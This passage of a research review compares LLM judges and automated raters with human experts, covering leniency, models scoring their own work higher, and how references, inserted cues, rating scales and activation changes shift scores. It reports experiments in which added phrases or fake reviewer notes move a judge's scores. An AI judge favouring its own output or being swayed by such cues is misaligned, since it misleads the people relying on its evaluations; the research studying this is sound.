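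Adding such a panel would make this a useful way to study tacit knowledge. Because everyone would have the same documents, a consistent gap between the panel and the models would have to come from how they interpreted the documents or from what else they knew. Experts can't forget their own experience, and LLMs can't entirely set aside their training data, even when instructed to.

Files differ much more in how much evidence they contain when a government compares policies or a foundation compares charities. An established programme may have several published trials, while a new one may be described only in a short proposal, though a few people know how well it works. The theory predicts that an automated rater will underrate the new programme if it is good and overrate it if it is bad. Neither the Unjournal comparison nor Thelwall's study tests this, and the elicitation test couldn't, because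 it used one file per question.

To test it, researchers would need scores from experts and an automated rater for the same options, and a separate measure of how well documented each option is. They would also need to analyze strong and weak options separately, so that opposite errors don't cancel out, and have a second panel sort the options into those two groups to avoid regression to the mean.

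### Merchant risk

Payment networks classify businesses by type, such as grocery shops or telemarketing firms, and some types have much more fraud and more disputed payments than others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, asked five LLMs to write short guides to merchant risk. Each guide described five levels of risk, with examples of businesses at each. The five models then scored all the guides, including their own, on a ten-point scale for accuracy, quality of reasoning, consistency, completeness and practical use. Using the same scale and criteria, 26 experts from the payments industry scored the guides without knowing which model had written each one.

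The LLM scores were 0.46 points higher than the experts' on average, and were higher in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and guide. The table shows how the models scored their own guides.

| Model | Experts' score for its guide | Its own score for its guide | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.88 | 9.08 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 8.80 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 9.34 | +1.14 |
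| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 9.08 | +1.03 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.52 | +0.79 |

A gap of half a point is large here because the experts' scores for the best and worst guides differed by only 1.15 points. If a company accepted guides that scored at least 8.5, two of the five would pass on the experts' scores, and all five would pass if each model marked its own.

The models' favouritism towards their own work explains only a small part of the leniency. Without the five self-ratings, their scores would still be about 0.42 points too high. Hiding the authors' names reduced the overall offset only from 0.46 to 0.43.

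Wang and colleagues also compared each judge with the average of the other four. By that standard, GPT-5.1 scored its own guide 0.33 points too low, although it matched the experts almost exactly. It looked severe because the other judges were lenient. Comparing LLM judges with each other can't reveal a bias they all share.

The researchers infer that judges which seem self-critical are the most realistic, based on how two models scored one guide each. The large number of experts gives a precise average for these five guides, and repeating each LLM rating ten times shows how consistent the judges are, but neither makes up for having only five guides. The experts all worked for the same payment network, so they may share its views on what makes a good guide. Wang and colleagues also checked the guides against real transactions, but this tested the models' knowledge of merchant risk, not the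 scores they gave as judges.

### Arabic language and culture

*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) used many more items. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 questions about their dialects and cultures, and graded 302 answers from three LLMs. Five LLM judges then graded the answers with the same rubrics, but no judge graded answers from its own developer's models. The human experts gave the answers an average score of 36%.

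| Judge | Answers graded | Offset in percentage points | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 302 | −1.1 | 10.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 204 | +2.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 199 | +3.3 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 302 | +6.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen Plus | 300 | +6.6 | 12.4 |

Four of the five judges were more lenient than the experts. GPT-5.4's average was close to the experts', but its score for a typical answer was 10 points away from theirs. Grok's offset was also small because many of its errors cancelled out, but it had the largest average error.

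The study's scoring system makes leniency more likely. Each rubric gives points for things that a good answer should contain. The expert then reads the answer and adds a penalty for each error in it. The judge decides whether each error on the expert's list is present. Since the expert lists only errors they found, the judge can agree with a penalty or miss it but can't add a new one, so every disagreement about a penalty makes the judge more lenient than the expert.

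One question asked for the nicknames of two Iraqi banknotes. An answer from Meta's Muse Spark earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 for six errors, so its score was −70%. A judge that overlooked two of the 5-point errors would give it −43%. Missing a few errors could therefore make a score much too high, even if the judge had no general tendency to score generously. The same logic implies that GPT-5.4, whose offset was slightly negative, gave less credit than the experts did for required content.

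In ordinary use, though, judges would not have an expert's list of an answer's errors. They would have to find the errors themselves and would probably miss more of them. The scoring system may therefore exaggerate the judges' tendency to be generous while understating how lenient they would be without an expert's help.

All five judges made errors that were 1.8 to 4.8 points larger on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to implicit knowledge. A judge can check a verb form against a rubric, but it may need a native speaker's experience to tell whether a phrase sounds authentic. This fits the argument that practitioners know things they haven't written down. But experts may also grade cultural questions less consistently, and the study can't separate the two explanations because only one expert graded each answer.

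Iraqi experts recorded misattributed cultural facts about 117 times as often per answer as Egyptian experts did, but invented facts only 1.7 times as often. Invented facts are easier to recognise objectively, so Abdoli and colleagues suspect that much of the larger difference comes from stricter grading by the Iraqi experts. If so, a judge that applied one standard to both dialects would look more lenient compared with the Iraqi experts than with the Egyptian ones.

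### Software tests and maintainers

In software, by contrast, the automated rater is often a test suite that gives the same result every time. The expert reference is the judgement of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to include. A test suite can still pass changes the maintainers would reject, or fail changes they would accept.

Suppose a task asks a programmer to make a website reject invalid dates, but the test also requires an error message with particular wording that the task never mentioned. If the programmer's solution is correct but words the message differently, the test rejects it and is too severe. Another programmer produces the right wording by copying 200 lines from elsewhere in the project. This solution passes, but a maintainer might refuse it because programmers would have to make every future change to those lines twice, so here the test is too lenient.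 The person who wrote the tests may not have known the maintainers' standards, many of which are unwritten, or may have had no simple way to check them.

Errors in the two directions can cancel out, as in the triage example, so a test suite can pass the right number of solutions even when many of those solutions are wrong. Adding tests might catch some of the bad solutions, but each new test could also reject a good one for not meeting a requirement that wasn't in the task.

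## What experts say the automated rating misses

Side-by-side ratings show how much an automated rater differs from experts, but not why. Some researchers have asked experts to explain their ratings, or compared experts' written comments with a model's. These explanations suggest that automated raters lack three kinds of knowledge: facts that people in a field know but haven't written down, skill in recognising a good case, and local context that nobody gave the rater. Experts also complain about mistakes that a rater could have caught using published sources.

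### Dietitians, psychologists and an early LLM judge

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert read 25 pairs of answers to questions in their own field, with one answer in each pair written by GPT-4o and the other by GPT-3.5. All of these models are now old. The experts and GPT-4 chose the better answer overall, then answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate, and briefly explained their choices. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts when given a standard prompt and when told to act as an expert in the field.

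| Question about the answers | Dietetics, standard prompt | Dietetics, expert prompt | Mental health, standard prompt | Mental health, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

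The dietitians agreed with one another on which answer was better overall 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so GPT-4 with the standard prompt got about halfway from chance to the experts' own level. The figures for single aspects such as clarity are very imprecise because each covers only about ten questions. Three questions could account for the drop from 70% to 40% for clarity. Likewise, one extra match out of 25 would produce the expert prompt's 4-point gain in overall agreement.

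One dietitian objected to an answer's misleading claim that carbohydrates alone increase a health risk. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked problems like these. It also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred short ones. Another psychologist pointed out that too much information might make a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder worry unnecessarily.

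Only the last of these comments clearly depends on experience with patients. Textbooks and clinical guidelines probably cover the other two, so GPT-4 failed to apply documented knowledge. A newer model might do better on those two without any knowledge that professionals haven't written down.

Szymanski and colleagues also asked lay people which answers were better overall, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts because developers had tuned it on lay people's preferences. But the gap amounts to only four or five of the 25 pairs. The experts were also not necessarily right about everything. Lay readers may be better judges of whether an answer meant for the public is clear, though not of whether it is true.

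Newer LLM judges still disagree with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three LLMs on the official exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes about public contracts. The models did reasonably well on the multiple-choice test, but all three failed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment. LLM judges' marks often differed from those of the official examining committee. This is a case report on three candidates, so it can't establish a general bias. The faults in the models' legal work included citing the wrong provisions, which anyone can check against the statute.

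### Knowing what matters in a field

Departmental reviewers often have knowledge that isn't in the file. The University of Sheffield's former Information School prepared for the UK's national research assessment by having two colleagues review each article that staff submitted. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues obtained the private ratings and reports for 58 articles for *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026). They had ChatGPT-4o, its smaller version and Gemini 2.0 Flash score each article 30 times on a scale of one to four stars.

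ChatGPT's average scores correlated moderately with the school's ratings, but the models rarely gave low scores. Gemini gave three stars in 95% of its readings of the PDFs. ChatGPT-4o, using the full texts, gave the same average score of 3.17 to one article from the school's lowest group and one from its highest.

Two of the researchers read 15 of the human reports alongside 45 LLM reports. The human reports were shorter and more specific, and showed more knowledge of the field. The LLMs repeated phrases from the scoring guide and raised standard points, such as low response rates and limited generalisability. ChatGPT wrote about 800 words on one 180-word abstract, and it suggested improvements without being asked, even to an article it gave top marks.

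According to the human report on one article, the results might be useful where the study took place but were unlikely to be noteworthy elsewhere. Gemini's response included praise for the article's "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Langfeldt and colleagues point out that authors hardly ever describe their own work as useless outside the place they studied, so a rater that relies on the article will have difficulty reaching that conclusion. A reviewer who knows the field's existing findings and priorities can reach it easily. This would explain why the LLMs overrated weak articles in particular. The researchers also suggest, more simply, that LLMs give high scores to encourage users.

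The human and LLM reports may also differ for other reasons. The school's research lead condensed two reviews into one report for each article, which would make the human reports shorter regardless of what the reviewers knew. The reviewers also knew whose work they were reading, so some of what looks like field knowledge may be an opinion of a colleague. They sometimes praised things outside the official criteria, such as an extensive bibliography, and an LLM that gives no credit for these is following the instructions more closely.

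### Facts and context outside the file

Sometimes the missing information is written down, but the rater isn't given it. When ChatGPT read only the abstracts of the Sheffield articles, it criticised one study for not describing its participants or how the researchers had coded the data, although the full article described both.

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) shows that an organisation can know a lot that isn't in its files. GiveWell directs donations to health programmes in poor countries. Between May and September 2025, it asked LLMs to "red team" (look for flaws in) its research on six kinds of programme, including bed nets and water chlorination. It gave them its published report on each programme, internal documents and an AI-written summary of the academic literature, and asked for about 15 criticisms. Staff then decided which were worth investigating.

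GiveWell's staff found about 85% of the models' criticisms unhelpful. Some concerned data that GiveWell doesn't use. Others relied on invented evidence, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. There was also no solid basis for the claim that a problem might reduce a programme's cost-effectiveness by 15 to 25%. In December 2025, the staff's informal impression was that about 30% of newer models' criticisms were useful.

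GiveWell lists 17 of the models' criticisms as worth pursuing. Staff had already thought of 11 of them, but these weren't in the material they gave the models. One of the 11 was that charities treating malnutrition may hire local health workers away from other valuable work. The other six were new to the staff. One of these was that malnutrition programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their worst, so some would gain weight even without treatment. GiveWell agrees that this regression to the mean probably inflates its estimates.

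Collecting the documents and running the prompts took about 15 minutes per programme, and reviewing the output took about an hour. The six programmes took 7.5 hours in total, or roughly 26 minutes of staff time per criticism worth pursuing and 75 minutes per new one, not counting the time needed to investigate them. GiveWell thinks this is worthwhile for subjects it has studied less, such as syphilis screening, where the AI-written summary included studies that staff hadn't seen. The models rarely found anything new about bed nets, which GiveWell has researched thoroughly.

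The prompt required a fixed number of criticisms however good the research was, so these results don't measure severity. But an organisation that used the number of criticisms as a score would make good research look bad, much as the LLM judge did when it over-reported errors in mental-health summaries.

Experts can also notice gaps because they did the work themselves. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists and engineers at NASA write questions about their own papers. An LLM system answered from the papers, and the experts commented aloud as they read the answers. One had asked about a safety system's benefits during "nominal operation". The system operates only in a crash, and the answer didn't reflect that a crash can't be nominal operation. In an earlier phase, an expert judged an answer about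 testing a set of microphones accurate but incomplete, because it left out the test that had taught the team most about improving the equipment.

In that earlier phase, two experts and an AI developer separately described the problems in 68 answers. They used 49 different labels, of which 20 were shared, 15 came only from the experts and 14 came only from the developer. The developer focused more on how the model extracted and processed information, while the experts focused more on scholarly quality and whether an answer would mislead a reader.

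Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't have an automated rater score the answers, so their study shows what a good rater would need to notice but not what LLM judges miss. They expect software could partly check citations, page numbers and mathematical notation, but think experts will still have to catch a missed main point or a plausible but false technical explanation. Their system generated the answers with Mixtral, an older open model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these errors.

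### Which of this knowledge could be written down

| Missing knowledge | Example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known in the field | Researchers elsewhere wouldn't find a study's results noteworthy | Usually, but it is hard to know in advance which facts will matter |
| Skill in recognising a good case | How much information will help a patient and how much will cause worry | Partly, and examples may work better than asking experts for rules |
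| Local context | Which data an organisation's analysis actually uses | Yes, and it is often already on file |

GiveWell's test shows that even a deliberate effort to collect local context leaves a lot out, although this should be the easiest context to supply. Facts known in the field are harder to collect because there are so many of them. The NASA engineer could easily have written that a crash isn't nominal operation, but had no reason to until an answer got it wrong. People may also prefer not to put some facts in writing, such as a low opinion of a colleague's topic.

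Skill is the hardest to write down, but others may be able to describe it when experts can't. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studies how maths tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and summarised their approach in three steps. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o examples of replies by novice and expert tutors and asked it to infer how the experts decided what to say. They then asked people with no experience of maths tutoring to write replies, giving different groups different guidance. Those who used GPT-4o's guidance scored closer to the experts than those who used the steps from the interviews.

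GPT-4o also scored the replies, so it may have favoured those that followed its own advice. Cho and colleagues checked its scoring by having experienced tutors rate 40 replies. The improvement came mainly from how the replies communicated with the child, so it may not extend to skills such as spotting a flawed experiment.

An LLM judge may not learn to apply an expert's reasons even when she writes them down. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested LLM judges on explanations for predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. The judges received one legal expert's written comments on other examples, then decided whether each explanation was sufficient. In most set-ups, their agreement with her was only "fair", meaning a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) between .2 and .4. Even that level of agreement is uncertain because the test used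 only 30 documents. The expert's verdicts were stable, but different LLMs often gave different verdicts on the same document.

### How far to trust the explanations

People usually explain a judgement after making it, and they may give the reasons that sound most professional instead of the ones that influenced them. The LLM's explanations have the same problem. Szymanski and colleagues recorded GPT-4's choice and then asked it why that answer was better. Its reasons were often generic, but we can infer little from this about what determined its choice.

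Experts' comments also leave out problems they didn't think to look for, so they aren't a complete record of what is wrong with an answer. Only one of the ten NASA experts noticed false citation details without prompting, and that was because the LLM had got the expert's own name wrong. With a checklist, at least five found such errors.

Many of these experts had an interest in the result. GiveWell's staff decided which criticisms of GiveWell's research deserved attention, and the NASA experts judged accounts of their own papers. The dietitians and psychologists preferred answers that told readers to see a professional, which is often good advice but also brings them clients. GPT-4 generally shared this preference, though, so the preference can't explain much of their disagreement with the model.

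An expert's explanation also can't show that their rating was more accurate. The Sheffield reviewer may have been right that a study mattered only locally, or may have undervalued an unfashionable topic, and would probably have written much the same comment either way. To find out, someone would have to check whether researchers elsewhere later used the results.

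## Experiments that change what the rater reads or learns from

Experts' comments can suggest why an automated rater disagrees with them, but confirming a cause takes an experiment. Suppose a rater scores essays with references 8 points higher, on average, than essays without them. The references may have raised the scores, or better students may use more references. A researcher can separate these explanations by adding references to essays that had none, changing nothing else, and having the rater score both versions. If the added references raise the average score by only 2 points, most of the 8-point difference probably comes from something else.

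LLM judges often give the same text different scores, so measuring the effect of added references takes many essays or several scores for each. Adding references also makes an essay longer. To rule out an effect of length, the researcher could make a third version with the same number of extra words but no references.

If the change doesn't affect the essay's quality, the experts' original scores still apply, so any rise in the automated score raises the offset by the same amount. Whether this is an improvement depends on the starting offset, since two extra points bring a severe rater closer to the experts but take a lenient one further away.

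### Abstracts and full texts

Journal articles are convenient for testing how the amount of evidence affects a score, because each includes a summary. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open-weight LLMs score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals on the four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment. Each model scored every article five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text.

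| Model | Average from title and abstract | Average from full text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.456 | 2.605 | +0.149 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.690 | 2.944 | +0.254 |

The average rose in every journal, whereas shrinkage alone would leave it about where it was. One possible explanation is that the LLMs count missing evidence against a paper, and an abstract has little room for details of the methods. Another is that a full text gives authors more room to argue for the importance of their work. Thelwall asked the LLMs for separate scores for rigour, originality and significance, and comparing those would help distinguish the two explanations. If missing details are the cause, the score for rigour should rise most.

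No experts scored these articles, so the experiment can't show which input produces scores at the right level. Experts did rate the small set of Sheffield articles, and there too Langfeldt and colleagues found that the full text tended to raise ChatGPT's scores without improving their correlation with those ratings. Since the models already overrated weak articles, the extra text probably made them more lenient.

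Thelwall found earlier that ChatGPT scores articles more accurately without the full text. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) interprets this as a sign that ChatGPT guesses a suitable score instead of evaluating the research. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) instead reports that correlations with expert scores are similar with or without the full text, but it also concludes that ChatGPT is guessing.

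The conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the correlations alone, because an abstract may contain most of the information needed to judge some qualities. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (2024) compared ChatGPT with reviewers of physics papers. The full text made no difference to the correlations for originality and significance, and the paper suggests that an abstract is enough to assess both. But ChatGPT became worse at assessing validity when it had the full text. This is better evidence of guessing, because validity depends on details that an abstract leaves out.

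Giving the rater more text also did not help with impact case studies, in which UK universities describe the benefits of their research outside academia. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024) gave ChatGPT different parts of the same case studies and compared its scores with the average expert score for each department.

| Text given to ChatGPT | Correlation with departmental scores |
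|---|---|
| Title | .235 |
| Title and summary | .337 |
| Title, summary and details of the impact | .140 |
| The same, plus the underpinning research | .147 |
| Whole document | .175 |

ChatGPT was too generous with every input, and its average was well above the experts' 3.24 stars. Universities write these cases to persuade assessors, so the details may have pushed even weak ones towards the top score. If nearly every case gets four stars, the scores can't distinguish good cases from bad ones.

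### Checking an answer without its source

A rater that can't see the relevant evidence may miss mistakes as well as merits. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house, found three passages, and answered that they didn't give enough information to determine the cost. An LLM judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also read the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price range per square foot.

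Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. They scored each judge by averaging the share of unsupported claims it flagged and the share of supported claims it left alone. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the source did much better than the best one without it.

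A source helps a judge only if it is the right one. Giving a judge a plausible but irrelevant document of the same length raised the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Wrong evidence can therefore make a judge too severe, just as missing evidence can make it too lenient. A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

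These errors can make the work worse if someone acts on the judge's comments. In one test, an LLM revised answers that had to meet explicit requirements, such as a word limit. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. Answers the LLM revised using comments from a judge that hadn't seen the task met 70%, while those it revised without comments met 87%.

Kumar and colleagues derived predictions from a general theory of control systems before running their experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, only 32 met the numerical standard they had set, and 50 were correct about direction. The measured effects of adding the source are therefore more convincing than the theory.

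### Reference answers

A reference answer gives a judge something to compare with the answer it is marking. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked financial professionals to write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six LLMs answered all of them. Experts marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct, or as incorrect if it contained any mistake. Krumdick and colleagues then gave LLM judges different references and measured the judges' agreement with the experts. The table covers questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

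| Reference given to the judges | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | .69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified as correct | .61 |
| Taken from a different question | .50 |
| None | .46 |
| Written by a person, then edited to be wrong | .21 |

An irrelevant reference made little or no difference, so the benefit came from the content of the correct references, not from the extra text. References were most useful on questions that the judge couldn't answer itself. When GPT-4o chose between two answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was .86 on questions it had answered correctly and .16 on the others.

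The experts who marked the finance answers saw the same references as the judges. Some of the improvement may therefore come from experts and judges following the same document, including any mistakes in it. Kappa also doesn't show whether judges working without a reference were too lenient or too severe.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges without a reference answer tended to accept wrong answers in all three languages tested. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the typical effect was smaller. On a subset of answers that people had also marked, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

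The leniency can be much smaller when several judges must agree. *JuryProbe* (2026) gave a panel of three judges 190 claims containing deliberate errors. Without references, all three judges accepted 10 of the claims. With trusted references, the panel accepted none unanimously.

Judges may also follow a reference that is wrong. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studies judges that check the values an AI system enters when it uses other software, such as the date in a hotel booking. The researchers replaced the correct value in each reference with a wrong one and left the rest of the text alone. On two benchmarks, the judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

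*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a different problem with factual questions. When a reference contradicted what a judge had learned in training, the judge's scores became unreliable because it didn't consistently follow the reference. Prior knowledge may explain the difference. An LLM learns the capitals of countries in training, but not which night a customer wants to stay in a hotel, so it has more reason to rely on the reference for the booking.

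Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for the 40 questions they took from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark, and found that 15 of the references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues asked judges to check summaries of news articles. Giving the judges the article increased the share of their complaints that were justified, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of that gain. A good summary can mention different facts from the reference, and a judge may treat each difference as an error.

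*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) shows how much the benefit of a reference answer depends on the task. With a reference, 11 of 14 specialised judging models identified the better answer in 90% to 93% of cases on a benchmark of mostly checkable questions. On a set of tasks with detailed instructions, a small judge was right in 28% of cases with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist. Essays and policy proposals have many acceptable forms too, so a single reference answer could lead a judge to mark a good but unusual response too harshly.

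### Keywords, citations, length and prestige

Other experiments keep the evidence the same and add something that shouldn't affect the score. In 2024, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues studied LLMs that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. The LLMs called more passages relevant than human assessors did, often when a passage contained words from the query. To test whether the words were responsible, the researchers inserted them into random and irrelevant passages. Many of the LLMs then labelled these passages as relevant. The experiment is unusually useful because it tested a suspected cause of disagreements already observed between LLMs and people.

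Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven kinds of cue on seven LLM judges. They made versions of answers to 4,500 questions that kept the factual content but changed the tone, added wording or added a note about the source. The judges scored each version from 1 to 10. The table shows the average effects on Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers an average score of 5.84.

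| Change to the answer | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Statement that it has been carefully revised | +0.78 |
| A few scholarly terms | +0.17 |
| A few extra explanatory or linking phrases | +0.16 |
| An academic-style citation | +0.02 |
| Label naming GPT-4 as the author | +0.01 |
| Label naming an outdated model, such as GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Note that most reviewers found it helpful | −0.46 |
| Label linking the author to a disliked group, such as extremists | −0.94 |
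| Note that most reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the average score for all seven judges, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by at most 0.24 points, excluding two kinds that lowered scores, one of which was the note about satisfied reviewers. Llama may penalise any note about reviewers, regardless of its content. Comparing the two reviewer notes removes that effect and leaves a difference of 1.10 points.

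Some of these effects may not be biases. If 87% of reviewers really found an answer unhelpful, that is some evidence that it is bad, and a sensible expert might also lower the score. Xu and colleagues define any response to these cues as bias because the answer hasn't changed. They didn't show the cues to experts, so their experiment measures how easily the cues move a judge's score, but not how far they move it from an expert's.

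The effect of length can depend on the language. *BabelJudge* (2026) added redundant text to answers and measured how readily a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, was misled. The model's susceptibility was 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi, so testing it only in English would underestimate the problem.

Comparisons without an experiment can make such a bias look larger than it is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) had LLM judges and lay people rate how verbose 25 models were. The models' average word counts correlated at .87 with the judges' ratings but only .44 with people's. However, the human averages were noisy, with an estimated reliability of .31. Correcting for this noise by dividing .44 by the square root of .31 gives about .79, so the noise could explain most of the gap.

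A plausible explanation can have a larger effect than a few extra words. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can read images as well as text. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made the judges reject it 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often. Explanations written to persuade worked no better on average than plain ones. Of the answers they had previously called definitely incorrect, judges accepted 10% when the added explanation gave no support for the answer and 36% to 39% when it was plausible. The judges were therefore responding mainly to the argument rather than to the presence of an explanation.

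Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) had an LLM evaluate economics papers while they varied the authors' affiliation, reputation and gender. The model favoured papers attributed to prestigious institutions, renowned economists and men. A funder can prevent this by removing names before scoring, unless the model recognises the work.

### Rating scales and rating people together

A rater's instructions can affect its scores more than any of these cues. When Xu and colleagues told their judges to be strict, the average score for the original answers fell from about 8.5 to about 5.5. A gap of a point or two between a model's scores and the experts' may therefore come more from the wording of the prompt than from the model.

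Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, tested the effects of the rating scale and of rating people together. They first had GPT-5-mini rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies on a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). When it rated them one at a time, about 60% got a 3 and hardly any got a 1. They then asked it to give a 1 to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth and so on, but it gave only 0.2% of the executives a 1.

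Rating executives in groups of five spread the scores out more, but even then only 0.8% got a 1 on the quintile scale. To test whether the scores also became more accurate, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five levels of quality, then had a separate copy, which wasn't given the levels, rate them.

| Change from rating one at a time to groups of five | Executives, ordinary scale | Executives, quintile scale | Applications, ordinary scale | Applications, quintile scale |
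|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | +0.21 | +0.11 | −0.27 | −0.49 |

Joint rating made the model more lenient towards executives and less lenient towards applicants. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever tendency dominates when the model rates people separately. The model had given most executives a 3, so comparison allowed it to give more of them high ratings. It had rated weak applications too highly, and comparison made their weakness apparent.

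Rating applications in groups of five also made the ratings more accurate. On the ordinary scale, the average difference between an application's rating and its intended quality fell from about 0.75 to 0.51 points. But the same model wrote and rated the applications, so it may have recognised its own idea of a bad application. Experts might not agree that each application had the intended quality. Joint rating could also be unfair to a good applicant in a strong group, because the model may judge her against the others in the group.

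*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar problem with AI-written answers. When twelve judges rated answers one at a time without a reference, their scores bunched near the top of the scale. Showing two answers together can reduce this, since an answer that looks good alone may look worse beside a better one.

Rilke and Sliwka's last study supports the theory that LLM judges can shrink their scores. Online workers had typed out text from 100 images, spread over ten pages. GPT-5-mini saw a worker's result on one page and was told that the average over all workers was 42.5% correct. It then estimated the worker's overall percentage. Its estimates closely followed this equation:

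estimate = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the page)

This equals 42.5 + 0.525 × (page percentage − 42.5), which is Kelley's equation with a weight of 0.525. A worker who got 30% right on the page would receive an estimate of about 36%. According to Rilke and Sliwka, the estimates were close to the best possible given that information. The model had a numerical signal and the average, which an LLM judging essays usually doesn't have.

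Human raters had seen the same information in an earlier experiment. Their ratings were about 10 points higher when they knew that a worker's pay depended on the ratings, whereas GPT-5-mini's ratings didn't change. The human raters were recruited online and weren't experts, but managers may be generous for the same reason, which would make an unbiased model look harsh.

### Training data and a model's own writing

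LLM judges may favour their own text, but the reason is hard to isolate. The text may be better, or it may be in a style the judge would favour from any writer. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether self-recognition was a cause by training LLMs to identify their own writing. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it favoured its own text. This supports self-recognition as a cause, though the training may also have changed the models in other ways.

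Judges also favoured German discharge summaries that a different model had written, which self-recognition can't explain. Thelwall cites research suggesting that LLMs give higher scores to more predictable text. This might favour AI-written text whichever model wrote it, and text from a related model might be especially predictable to the judge.

A reference answer may reduce self-preference by giving the judge another basis for its score. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference among judges that had reference answers, and attributed this to the references. Testing that explanation would require the same judges to score the same answers without the references.

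The effect of training on expert or lay preferences is harder to establish. GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with dietitians and psychologists, but that comparison didn't vary its training. A direct test would train two copies of one model on ratings of the same items, one copy on experts' ratings and the other on lay people's. Both copies would then score new items, and their scores would be compared with ratings from a second group of experts. The training ratings should be averaged over enough people in each group to make the two sets equally reliable. Otherwise, the copy trained on lay ratings might do worse because those ratings were noisier, not because lay people value different things.

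Comparing GPT-5 with the image model trained on clock drawings can't replace this test, because the two differ in much more than their labels. The physics study can't replace it either, because the marked essays were only in the prompt, and training on thousands of them might teach a model more.

### Changing a judge's internal activations

Xu and colleagues also looked for the cues' effect inside the judges. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the judge gave its score. For each kind of cue, they compared the activations for original answers with those for versions that contained an unfavourable cue and had received a clearly lower score. The typical difference gave them a direction for that kind of cue.

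They then changed the activations of one layer directly:

new activations = old activations + *α* × direction

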